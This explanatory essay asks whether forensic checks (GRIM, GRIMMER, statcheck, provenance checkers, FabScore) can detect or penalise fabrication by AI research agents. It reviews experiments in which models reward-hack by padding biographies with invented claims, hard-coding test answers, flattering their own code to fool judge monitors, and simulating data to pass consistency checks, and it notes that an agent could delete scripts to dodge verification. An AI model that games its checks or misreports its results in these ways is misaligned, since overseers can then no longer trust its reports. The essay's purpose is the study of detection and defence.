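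- detail, the number of claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1
- correctness, the share of claims that the article supported
- quality, a language model's rating of the writing

The loophole came solely from a change in the weights, because Wong and colleagues counted the detail score twice. If a biography makes six claims and the article supports three, adding an invented claim raises the detail score by 1/15, which adds 0.13 to the total when doubled, and lowers correctness from 0.50 to 0.43. The total rises by 0.06. With equal weights, it would have fallen by about 0.005.

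A biography counted as reward hacking if its detail score was above 0.70 and its correctness below 0.20. The basic detectors deducted the sum of the three scores from a flagged biography. These are the average scores on test biographies:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights, no detector | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Double weight on detail, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
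| Double weight, basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Double weight, basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Before training, the model wrote four or five claims per biography, of which the article supported about one. After training without a detector, it wrote about 14, of which the article supported one or two. The model had learned to fill the paragraph with precise-looking details, which added roughly nine unsupported claims and almost no supported ones.

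The basic judge did not stop this, perhaps because it was too inaccurate even without being fooled. In an offline test on 93 biographies, it caught 29% of the reward-hacking ones and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. Before the penalty, a biography full of inventions earned 2.42 on average and a restrained one about 1.64. The expected deductions lower these scores to about 2.0 and 1.3. At that false-alarm rate, the judge would have had to catch about three-quarters of the reward-hacking biographies for restraint to score higher.

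In the improved version, Wong and colleagues used a more capable judge, lowered its threshold so that it flagged more biographies, and replaced the 500 hardest people in the training set with easier ones. They report that reward hacking fell by 86.2% compared with runs that had no detector. This figure is presumably in percentage points, because they also describe reward hacking as fully suppressed. The stronger judge and the lower threshold were both essential.

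The 86.2% refers to biographies that crossed both thresholds, not to invented facts. Under the improved judge, the model wrote about six claims per biography, and the article supported 32% of them. That is more than before training but well below the 49% the model reached when training had no loophole. Some of the unsupported claims will have been true, because the comparison covered only the first 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of each article. In a check of 25 biographies, human reviewers agreed with 88.5% of the verdicts on individual claims.

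The improved probe reduced reward hacking by only 9%. It caught 68% of the cases it was meant to flag in an offline test, but only about 30% of the reward hacking that emerged during reinforcement learning.

This reward already included a fact check, but the model fabricated anyway because other parts of the reward outweighed it. Even with the weights restored to equal, the biographies full of fabrications have a total score of 1.46, against 1.25 for those written under the improved judge. A developer who compared only the totals would choose the worse model. Faraday's reward is similar in structure, since it averages integrity with four other scores.

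The improved judge's success doesn't transfer easily to forensic checks. The judge was given the prompt and the biography but not the Wikipedia article, so it had to rely on what it had learned about famous people in training, and a more capable model has probably learned more. GRIM only tests whether a reported mean is possible, which requires no such knowledge. A judge would also lose most of this advantage when checking a research agent's work, because nobody knows the result of a new experiment in advance.

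### Zero scores from cheating and less dishonest runs

Zhou and Tao tested detectors that had already passed an offline test. They trained Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on short programming problems. The reward depended on one test that the model could see. Each problem also had two hidden tests, and an answer counted as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

Two of the detectors, SCL and Cut, truncate the model's reasoning, sample several answers from that point, and measure how often they match the model's final answer. A model that is going to cheat can often settle on its answer at once, so early agreement is suspicious. SCL does this at five points in the reasoning, and Cut does it only at the 25% mark. The third detector is a probe.

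For the offline test, Zhou and Tao measured how often a detector gave a higher score to a cheating answer than to an honest one. The probe managed this in 78% of pairs, SCL in 75% and Cut in 73%. A language-model judge scored 51%, little better than a coin toss, so they left it out. They then trained the model three times against each of the others, with these results:

| Detector | Cheating at the end of each run | Typical detector score |
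|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 98% | not applicable |
| Probe | 95%, 97%, 96% | almost exactly 0 |
| SCL | 16%, 94%, 88% | 0 |
| Cut | 93%, 13%, 9% | 0 |

In all six runs with SCL or Cut, the median score was zero, while cheating ranged from 9% to 94% of answers. The runs for each detector differed only in their random seed. In the runs with heavy cheating, the model had learned to cheat in ways that satisfied the measurement. Average scores did not reveal the cheating either. With Cut, the run that cheated most had the lowest average, 0.02, while the other two had 0.13 and 0.15. A GRIM failure rate of zero is ambiguous for the same reason, as the breathing-exercise example showed.

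The scores were partly bound to fall. Training penalised an answer only if it scored higher than the average for its group of eight, so it kept pushing scores down, however low they already were. Zhou and Tao acknowledge this. But runs with such different amounts of cheating also ended with the same score, which the penalty didn't guarantee.

The probe failed for a separate reason. In the offline test, it read the model's activations at the end of the program. During training, it read them after an added exchange in which the model said it had answered truthfully. At that position the probe's score was about a billionth from the first recorded step, so the penalty stayed close to zero and the model trained almost as if there were no detector. These runs therefore don't show whether a working probe would have succeeded or whether the model would have evaded it.

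Forensic checks could break in the same way. If an agent's tables weren't in a format that statcheck can read, the failure rate would be zero from the start of training. A developer can guard against this by running the check on reports with known errors, in the exact form that training will use.

The experiment shows that the same score can accompany very different behaviour, but three runs for each detector are too few to show how often this happens. They are also too few to establish that SCL and Cut reduced cheating. The cheating rate stayed at or below 16% in three of their six runs, and ended above 95% in the run without a detector and all three runs with the ineffective probe. Even if the penalties made no difference, there would be a one in six chance that all three low-cheating runs were among those six. Those three runs weren't honest either, and might have got worse if training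 had continued past step 120. Zhou and Tao also discarded an earlier Cut run that had collapsed into useless answers.

Only the hidden tests distinguished the runs, because they measured the programs directly and were not used in the reward.

### Why a fixed formula is easy to learn

The simulated detectors of Wong and colleagues worked because their mistakes were random. A fixed formula such as GRIM makes systematic mistakes, because it gives the same result every time for the same mean and sample size. No one has tested GRIM as a penalty, but it is fairly safe to infer that an agent could learn what it fails to detect.

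In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. They trained small language models on arithmetic with a perfect checker and then added errors to it. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematic wrong rejections had a similar effect, because the models learned to avoid the format that triggered them. Systematic wrong acceptances were much more harmful. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, and the models stopped improving.

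In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checkers in reinforcement learning, reports that 85.6% of answers were correct with a perfect checker. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python". If the word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The checker's overall error rate at the start predicted these results poorly, and Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy collapse completely even when the checker very rarely accepted wrong answers at first.

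Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error does the most harm when a model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce it. GRIM's blind spot easily meets that condition. Suppose all eight attempts in a group report a carelessly invented mean for 20 people. Each has a 20% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. Most such groups would therefore contain an attempt that avoided the penalty, and GRPO would reinforce it over the attempts that GRIM flagged.

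At the start of training, a detector that caught a random 80% of invented means would have the same effect as GRIM. With a reward of 1 for a positive result and a penalty of 1 for being caught, inventing a mean would earn 0.2 on average under either detector. That average would still be 0.2 after 1,000 training steps with the random detector, but with GRIM it would rise towards 1 as the agent came to favour means that pass. Running GRIM on a random half of the reports wouldn't help, because a mean of 3.50 from 20 people always passes. Provenance checks on a random share of reports come closer to the random detector, as long as nothing in a report reveals whether it will be checked.

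Adding more formulas wouldn't stop an agent that simulates its data, as the breathing-exercise example showed. Combining judges also helps less than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading language-model judges make such similar mistakes that together they are worth about two independent votes.

Forensic formulas have some advantages over the detectors in these experiments. Persuasive writing doesn't affect the arithmetic in GRIM. If the sample size and scale are right, GRIM never flags a correctly reported mean, so an honest agent has no false alarms to learn to avoid. Models also don't always exploit the gaps in a checker. In one study in the survey, incomplete software tests raised a model's training score by more than eight points, while its accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

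The outcome may depend largely on how much cheating there is when training starts. In a simple simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of wrong answers among those a faulty checker accepted. When the share started at 10%, training made correct answers more common. At 30%, correct answers became more common at first and then less common, and at 50% they declined from the beginning. The exact thresholds are specific to that simulation, but the pattern fits the argument about statcheck in journals, that a check researchers know about is most useful if most errors are honest mistakes.

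Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace strings of digits according to a set of rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right in those two places and wrong elsewhere. At the start, the model had learned equally from correct answers and from cheats. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. These audits were easy because the researchers could compute the right answer to every problem. A developer auditing a research agent's report would need another way to find out whether its numbers are true.

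## Held-out audits: the case for them and how they fail

The hidden tests in Zhou and Tao's experiment showed which models cheated most, because training had never rewarded a model for passing them. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott made a general argument for holding a test back in this way. His example is about alignment, which means an AI system has the aims its developers intended, but the reasoning also applies to whether a research agent reports its results honestly.

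### Discarding failed models or penalising failure

Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, one in ten of which produces an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 ideas, 10 would produce aligned models, of which nine would pass, and 90 would produce misaligned models, of which nine would also pass. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes therefore have a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. Since 18 models in 100 pass, they need between five and six attempts on average.

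Alternatively, developers can penalise failure during training. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model's parameters would turn a fail into a pass. Training with the penalty will probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. All 100 models then pass but only 10 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to about 10%, the same as with no test. MacDermott doesn't claim to have proved this, because a penalty may also affect the rest of the training in ways that are hard to predict.

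He compares the two methods to two ways of looking for a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers in the street and asks them, without warning, to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker. Someone who puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say the sentence in French will probably pay a passer-by who looked it up on ChatGPT, because the prize gives people a reason to learn that one sentence.

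### Weak tests, shared failures and small budgets

The 50% depends on how common aligned models are and how well the test separates them from the others. Bayes' rule gives the general result:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test. Aligned models are nine times as likely to pass as misaligned ones (a ratio of 90/10), so the odds after passing are even. But he accepts that both numbers could be much worse. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, the odds after passing are 2 to 99, and the model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Forensic checks can be weaker still. In Crone's sample of psychology articles, the ratio for means that passed GRIM was only 1.005, so a mean that passed was hardly more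 likely to be honestly reported than an unchecked one.

The calculation also assumes that each idea succeeds or fails independently. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, calls this very unrealistic, because the ideas come from people who talk to one another and the models learn from the same internet data. If one idea fails, the next is less likely to work. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes the test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes will get an aligned model 10% of the time, the same as without the test.

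Something similar could easily happen with research agents. If a developer tries several training recipes but always uses a judge that scores positive results higher, every recipe may produce agents that fabricate. Discarding the agents that fail an audit would then select for the ones whose fabrications pass it.

Discarding models is also expensive. In the reply's example, an organisation can afford to throw away only a few training runs, at $10 billion each. With an 18% pass rate, the first three models have a 55% chance of all failing. An organisation that can't afford a fourth has to use a model that failed or give up, and it might reasonably care more about making the first attempt succeed.

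The reply's main objection is that a penalty can sometimes do more good than harm. If the penalty makes the test useless but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developers do better than they would by discarding failures. This is possible in principle, and training against a detector doesn't always make it useless. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector stayed accurate when used as a penalty, while the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. But if all the developers' models pass the test they were trained against, that test can't show whether 60% of them are aligned or 10%. The developers need another test, preferably one kept out of training.

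### How repeated use wears out an audit

The reply recommends using a good test on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad. This is more efficient than trying ideas at random, but it means developers choose what to try next partly based on the test. MacDermott acknowledges that developers usually use earlier scores to guide the next attempt, and that they aim for the highest score they can get instead of stopping at the first pass. He thinks this causes far fewer problems than training on a test directly, though he accepts that it can cause some.

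Statisticians have studied a similar problem with holdout sets. An analyst sets aside part of the data, develops a model on the rest, and uses the holdout to estimate how well the model will work on new cases. The estimate is trustworthy if the model doesn't depend on the holdout. Hardt (2015) explains in the blog post *The reusable holdout* that the model does depend on it as soon as the analyst sees a score and changes the model in response. In machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many models and see each one's score on the same hidden data, scores can keep rising after the models have stopped improving.

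The paper behind the post, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, shows in an experiment how large the error can be. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label. The measurements contained no information about the labels, so no method could predict new labels with better than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst picked measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout, and combined 500 of them. The resulting model appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout.

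The analyst had used the same holdout to choose the measurements and to judge the result. In a set of 10,000 cases, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.01. One correlation that small is worthless, but the analyst had selected 500 measurements whose correlations all pointed the right way in that holdout, and together they raised the score from 50% to 63%. The advantage disappeared on fresh data.

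Dwork and colleagues' solution, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that shows the analyst very little of the holdout. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares its average in the training data with its average in the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, plus a little random noise), the algorithm returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with noise added. With Thresholdout, the simulated analyst no longer got a misleading 63%. The algorithm can safely report a number of large disagreements that grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size, and it can report far more agreements.

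A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), gives a simpler argument for limiting what an audit reveals. After an analyst receives k yes-or-no answers, at most 2^k different histories could have shaped the next analysis. If any one analysis has a probability β of giving a misleading result on fresh data, the probability after k answers is at most 2^k × β. After ten answers, a one-in-a-million risk could rise to about one in a thousand. A detailed table may convey as much as thousands of yes-or-no answers, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

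This suggests that auditors of research agents should tell developers only whether an agent passed, not which reports failed or why. Developers could then submit several versions without learning much about the tasks in the audit. Alternatively, the auditors could use new tasks each time. Producing new reports takes the developer some computing time, but this is usually much easier than recruiting new patients for a trial.

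However, the reusable holdout only ensures that an agent's failure rate on the audit tasks is close to its failure rate on other tasks of the same kind. It doesn't improve the check itself. Suppose a developer has 20 training recipes. Fourteen produce agents that type invented means into their tables, four produce agents that simulate whole datasets, and two produce honest agents. A GRIM audit with plenty of small-sample reports removes the 14, which raises the honest share from a tenth to a third. The developer then makes 20 new recipes by varying the six that passed. If the variants behave like the originals, about 13 of the new agents simulate their data, and all 20 pass however many fresh tasks the auditors use. Further rounds can't raise the honest share above a third.

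Anthropic researchers faced a related design problem when they had AI agents look for ways to correct misbehaviour in other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each agent improves its method on one benchmark, and the researchers judge the result on another. According to Anthropic's online account, they never show the agent this second benchmark. It must test the same failure mechanism in a new scenario, subject area or format. To test for hallucination, for example, the researchers use a different dataset.

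Testing a correction on held-out tasks is a sensible way to find out whether it works beyond the benchmark that produced it. But an audit of fabrication also has to catch new methods, such as a switch from invented means to simulated data, and that requires holding out a different kind of check.

### The Aether experiment

An audit can also deteriorate without anyone using its results. In 2026 Aether Research, an AI safety organisation, trained the language model Qwen3-8B against one detector at a time and measured what happened to the others. The model wrote programs to solve short problems and got a reward of 1 if its program passed a single public test. It could cheat by writing the expected answer into the code. Models that stayed honest solved only about 60% of the problems, so the model could gain by cheating. Aether subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to the detector's suspicion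 score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by a weight that was often 1.

Four of the six detectors were language-model judges. A weak model (Claude Haiku 3) and a stronger one (DeepSeek's chat model) each judged in two ways, by reading only the program or by also reading the chain of thought. Before training, the Haiku judge ranked a cheat above an honest answer about 90% of the time, and the DeepSeek judge about 99%. The other two detectors were probes, one for deception in general and one for cheating on these problems. Both probes used the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, so any change in a probe's accuracy had to come from what the trained model wrote, not from the kind of internal shift that Wong and colleagues observed.

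Aether measured evasion and degradation separately. Suppose a detector gives cheats an average score of 0.9 and honest answers an average of 0.1, and the developer flags everything above 0.5. If training brings the average cheat down to 0.4, most cheats go unflagged, and the model has evaded the detector. But the detector can still tell cheats from honest answers, and lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch most of them again. Degradation is a loss of that ability. Aether measured it with d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

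d′ = (mean score of cheats − mean score of honest answers) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation here is a typical value for the two groups. At d′ = 0, the groups have the same average and the detector is no better than chance. If the scores in each group follow normal curves with equal spreads, d′ = 1 means that a randomly chosen cheat scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 76% of the time.

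In one run, the researchers penalised the model using the Haiku judge that read the chain of thought. The model responded by writing hundreds of times that its code was perfect and excellent, and the Haiku judges' suspicion ratings for cheats fell to zero. The DeepSeek judges still rated cheats as suspicious, but they began to rate honest answers as suspicious too, probably because the model praised its correct programs in the same way. For the DeepSeek judge that read the chain of thought, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which means its chance of ranking a random cheat above a random honest answer fell from 99.6% to 81%. Both probes lost all ability to tell cheats from honest answers, because they rated everything as suspicious.

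The model had learned a habit that fooled Haiku, and the habit changed the text that every detector read. It therefore also impaired DeepSeek and the probes, though nobody had trained the model to fool them. Unexpectedly, DeepSeek failed mainly by flagging honest answers as cheating, so a developer who tracked only how suspicious it rated the cheats would have noticed little wrong.

Averaged over many runs, the effect on the other detectors depended on which detector supplied the penalty. Penalties from the Haiku judges tended to degrade the probes, and penalties from a probe degraded all four judges, perhaps more than they degraded the other probe. Penalties from the DeepSeek judges made most of the other detectors better at telling cheats from honest answers. The model rarely evaded the DeepSeek judges. When its cheats did get slightly lower suspicion scores from DeepSeek, they usually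 got much lower scores from the other detectors too. Aether warns that this last finding is an extrapolation from very small changes, such as a score of 0.9 instead of 1.0.

These averages come from a few dozen runs with one model and one set of problems, and some of the error margins are wide. They include only runs in which the cheating rate exceeded 10% at some point. Most detectors also got slightly worse without any penalty, presumably because the model's answers changed as it learned to cheat, so the researchers subtracted this effect. The experiment is good evidence that a detector can degrade without being part of the reward, but much weaker evidence about which pairs of detectors are safe to use together. Aether says it could not have predicted the direction of some of the effects.

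Evasion spread from one detector to another more consistently than degradation did, so a held-out detector might still be useful after training if the developer chose a new threshold for it. To choose the threshold, the developer would need answers from the trained model that are already known to be honest or dishonest. Aether's researchers could tell which answers were honest by checking the programs, but the developer of a research agent would have to investigate individual reports.

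The detectors that degraded tended to do so gradually, so running an audit several times during training might catch the problem early enough to stop. But each time the developer adjusts the training because of an audit score, the audit becomes less independent of the training, as any other holdout would.

### Forensic checks that fail together

No one appears to have repeated Aether's experiment with forensic checks, so applying it to them is partly inference. GRIM can't start treating honest reports as suspect, as the DeepSeek judges did, because its result depends only on the mean, the sample size and the number of decimal places. But like Aether's probes, it can stop being useful when an agent changes what it writes. If an agent switches from typing invented means to simulating datasets, all its fabricated reports pass GRIM, just as honest ones do. GRIM has no threshold to adjust, so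 for these reports, evading it is the same as degrading it completely.

Training on GRIM and holding out GRIMMER and statcheck would not avoid this if the agent learns to pass GRIM by simulating data. Simulated data pass all three checks, so the agent would pass the held-out pair without further training. The pair would still be useful against an agent that had learned to pass only GRIM. If the three checks were independent and each caught 80% of fabricated reports, only 0.8% of fabricated reports would pass all three, and the held-out pair would catch 96% of those from an agent that had learned to pass GRIM alone.

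Holding out GRIMMER does help against cruder evasion. Suppose an agent has learned to replace an invented mean of 3.48 from 20 people with 3.50, but still invents a standard deviation of 1.20. A whole number and its square are either both even or both odd. The 20 whole-number answers add up to 70, so their squares must also have an even sum, and the only possible standard deviations near 1.20 are 1.15, 1.19 and 1.24. GRIMMER would therefore reject 1.20, along with roughly three-quarters of the other two-decimal values in that range. Statcheck would also catch an invented p-value that didn't match the test statistic.

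The value of holding out GRIMMER therefore depends on how the agent learns to evade the checks, which the choice of penalty may influence. If the penalty uses only GRIM, the agent can pass by choosing rounder means. With a penalty on all three checks, simulating a dataset is easier, so adding consistency checks to the reward may push the agent towards the one method that none of them can detect. But an agent that writes code may find simulation easiest from the start, and then it makes little difference which of the three the developer holds out.

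Tests on individual records are more likely to remain useful. A simulated dataset with a consistent mean and standard deviation may still have clinic visits on Sundays or measurements that should be correlated but aren't, as GPT-4o's eye datasets did. Training an agent to pass GRIM gives it no reason to correct these flaws. Unusually large effects are another possible sign, though Crone's results suggest that they are far from conclusive. A provenance check is even more independent because it doesn't rely on the numbers looking wrong.

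Wong and colleagues found that random errors mattered more than initial accuracy when they used detectors as penalties. Similarly, the usefulness of a held-out audit depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the checks used in training. A record-level test that catches only 40% of simulated datasets would be more useful alongside a GRIM penalty than a perfect version of statcheck.

### What a developer can keep secret

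Developers can keep an audit secret by using an unpublished method, concealing which of several published tests they will run, or keeping the results out of the reward.

GRIM, GRIMMER and statcheck are published methods, so a language model's training data probably includes descriptions of them before any research training begins. The reply to MacDermott makes the same point about alignment tests, since internet data may already contain examples of the questions a developer plans to ask. An unpublished method would avoid this problem, but outsiders couldn't check it for errors, and it would be hard to justify accusing an agent, let alone a person, based on it.

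Concealing which tests will be run can work even if every test is public. Suppose auditors pick three tests at random from ten tests of individual records, and an agent has learned to pass only five of the ten. The agent will pass all three one time in 12. This protection depends on the tests requiring different preparation. If all ten checked whether reported statistics agree with one another, the agent could simulate one dataset, report statistics from it, and pass whichever three the auditors chose.

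Keeping audit results out of the reward doesn't require keeping the method secret. An agent may know exactly how GRIM works, but if its reports score the same whether they pass or fail, training gives it no direct reason to pass. It could still try to pass for another reason, such as expecting an audit. GPT-4o produced better fake eye datasets from instructions alone, and an agent that knows the tests could in principle give itself similar instructions.

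It can also be difficult to keep a check out of the reward. A judge like Faraday's might notice that a mean of 3.48 is impossible for 20 people, or decide to run GRIM itself, and lower the mark for integrity. GRIM would then be part of the reward even though the developer never added it. Penalties can also affect behavior they don't measure. Wong and colleagues cite work suggesting that a monitor that sees only a model's answers can still lead the model to obscure its reasoning. One possible reason is that a model trained to make its answers look safe learns to make everything it writes look safe.

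OpenAI had an accident of this sort when some of its graders were able to see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Developers often want to keep the chain of thought out of the reward so that they can read it for signs of misbehaviour. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees that OpenAI's evidence rules out a very large and obvious effect. But the evidence is consistent with an effect too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect and still strong enough to make the chain of thought a substantially worse guide to misbehaviour. A developer who discovered after training that the judge had been running GRIM would face the same difficulty. A low GRIM failure rate could no longer count as a held-out result, and the developer would need another check to find out how much the agent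 had adapted.

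## Tracing reported numbers to the runs that produced them

A developer who can no longer trust GRIM can still compare an agent's reported numbers with its saved output. Two tools for this appeared in 2026, and both found many false numbers that would pass forensic checks.

### An integrity audit of 135 papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten scientists proposed the problems as unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The agents had to run the experiments in code and submit a paper with the code and logs. The instructions required every number in the paper to trace to a log entry.

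A judge built on GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine models being tested, examined each of the 135 submissions four times. Only 21 passed its integrity check. Eleven of these came from GPT-6 Astra, six from GPT-5.6 Sol, four from Claude Opus 5.5 and none from the other six agents. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed to have completed work it hadn't. Only two contained hard-coded results presented as computed ones.

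The 84% failure rate covers more than fabrication. A submission failed if it missed any item on the integrity list, so an agent could fail by reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. The rate also depends on the judge. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions, and it passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' submissions the cleanest, so the original ranking probably wasn't just the result of an OpenAI model favouring its own family.

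### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 of the 135 submissions, comparing each with the agent's files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the source the paper described, 47 were in the files but belonged to something else, and six had no source. The 47 make up 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers drew the sample.

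About four in five unsupported numbers were therefore misattributed, meaning the agent reported a real number as the result of an experiment, metric or run that didn't produce it. One agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that figure belonged to the baseline, the existing method it was trying to beat. Another reported that its method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry in its files was a time of 1.57 seconds. The six numbers without a source may not be fabricated either, since some came from earlier literature and others may come from calculations the agent never saved.

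A misattributed number can pass consistency checks because a real experiment produced it. Suppose an agent tests two models on the same 500 questions. The baseline answers 356 correctly and the new method 341, but the agent reports the baseline's 71.2% as the new method's accuracy. The number passes GRIM because 356/500 is exactly 71.2%. If the agent also copies the baseline's standard deviation and test statistics, they will pass GRIMMER and statcheck. Tests on individual records would also find nothing wrong, because the baseline's data is real. GRIM can catch this kind of error only if the number happens to be impossible for the sample size reported with it, as when a mean of 3.48 from 25 people's whole-number scores is listed for a group of 20.

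It is hard to tell whether the agents made these mistakes carelessly or to improve their results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues see them mainly as poor record-keeping. But reporting a better number from another run as the new method's result can raise the score a judge gives, so training could reinforce even a careless mistake.

### How the provenance checker finds a source

The obvious check, searching the agent's files for each reported number, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. Misattributed numbers are in the files by definition, and large result files contain so many values that even a made-up number often matches one.

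Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files. It first collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It then looks for entries in the result files that round to the same value, ignoring large dumps of raw data. For each match, it calculates

score = shared words / √(words in either context × words in the paper's context)

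The paper's context is the surrounding text or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. An entry's context in the files is its label and file path. If the paper's context has 15 relevant words, the entry's has six, and three are shared, there are 18 distinct words in total and the score is 3/√(18 × 15) = 0.18. With only two shared words, there are 19 distinct words and the score is 0.118, just below the required 0.12.

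A number can also score well by chance if a file contains many similar values with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers put in place of the original in the same sentence. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The checker certifies a number only if it scores higher than all ten. In tests with values known to be wrong, this step cut the share certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

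In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", no decoy scored as high, and the checker certified the number. Another agent reported an error of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the number. The human label was also "wrong source".

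The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were traceable to the right source. The other seven were among the 53 unsupported numbers. A language model given the same evidence accepted 19 of those 53, but it also accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did.

### Why an uncertified number may be true

The checker certified only 23% of results, after adjustment for the sampling. Of the 126 labelled results it left uncertified, 80 were traceable. It missed some of these because their sentences reported several numbers, so the words describing each one made up only a small part of the context. In other cases, an unrelated entry had a better-matching label, or a dense table contained decoys that matched equally well.

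A penalty for every uncertified number would mostly punish honest reporting. The checker finds only 34% to 39% of traceable numbers, so an honest report with 20 results would have about 13 uncertified ones. At 0.1 each, the penalties would total 1.3, more than the reward for a positive result in the breathing-exercise example. The agent could reduce the penalty by reporting fewer results. It could also round its results, because the checker ignores whole numbers and numbers with one significant digit.

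It would be safer to inspect the uncertified numbers more closely and penalise only those found to be wrong. At the error rates in the labelled sample, about one in eight unsupported numbers would be certified and so go unpenalised.

Even in an audit, a higher share of certified numbers may not mean that more of the numbers are traceable. Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because in the labelled sample the checker found about half of the traceable numbers from both Sol and the other agents. But a checker that finds only half of the traceable numbers can't certify 76% of a paper's results with 92% precision, so it must have found a much larger share of Astra's, perhaps because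 Astra labels its files more clearly. A developer who saw the certified share rise during training would also need to rule out clearer labelling as the cause.

### Rerunning the code

In *FABSCORE*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check the experiments in research papers. The agent lists a paper's numerical results and figures, then reads the code and saved logs to see whether they support each one. If they don't settle the matter, it runs the code. It then labels each claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated, and classifies fabrications by whether the mismatch is in the data, the experiment or the reported result.

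Chen and colleagues use "fabrication" for any such mismatch, so the term also covers misattribution and some programming errors. They applied FabScore to 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers. It verified 50.0%, could not verify 28.8% and classed 21.2% as fabricated. The fabrication rate ranged from 53.6% for MLR-Agent, a research system from 2025, to 0.4% for FARS, from 2026. The overall rate depends heavily on which systems they included, and most of the papers came from 2024 and 2025 systems or a 2025 conference for AI-written work.

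Six human researchers reviewed the fabrications that FabScore had flagged in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144, a precision of 98.6%. They didn't search for fabrications it had missed. When Chen and colleagues ran FabScore with OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code, it flagged 337 claims in the same papers, and the reviewers confirmed 270. Unless the two versions divided the papers into claims very differently, the Claude Code version missed at least 100 fabrications, and the true rate in the full collection is probably well above 21.2%.

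Very few of these fabrications would fail a test like GRIM. The researchers attributed 2.9% of the 206 false results, or about six of the 1,479 fabrications, mainly to mathematically impossible values. They assigned each claim only one main cause, so others may also have been impossible, but a report can clearly be consistent and still misdescribe the work. AI reviewers at the 2025 conference had raised concerns about only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore found in the conference's submissions. The problems they noticed were usually contradictions within the paper.

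Chen and colleagues suggest using fabrication rates as a reward signal in training. However, an agent could avoid a penalty for a fabricated claim by deleting the relevant script, because missing code is one reason FabScore labels a claim unverifiable. Penalising unverifiable claims as well would penalise agents for honest experiments that take too long to rerun.

### Two case studies without reward hacking

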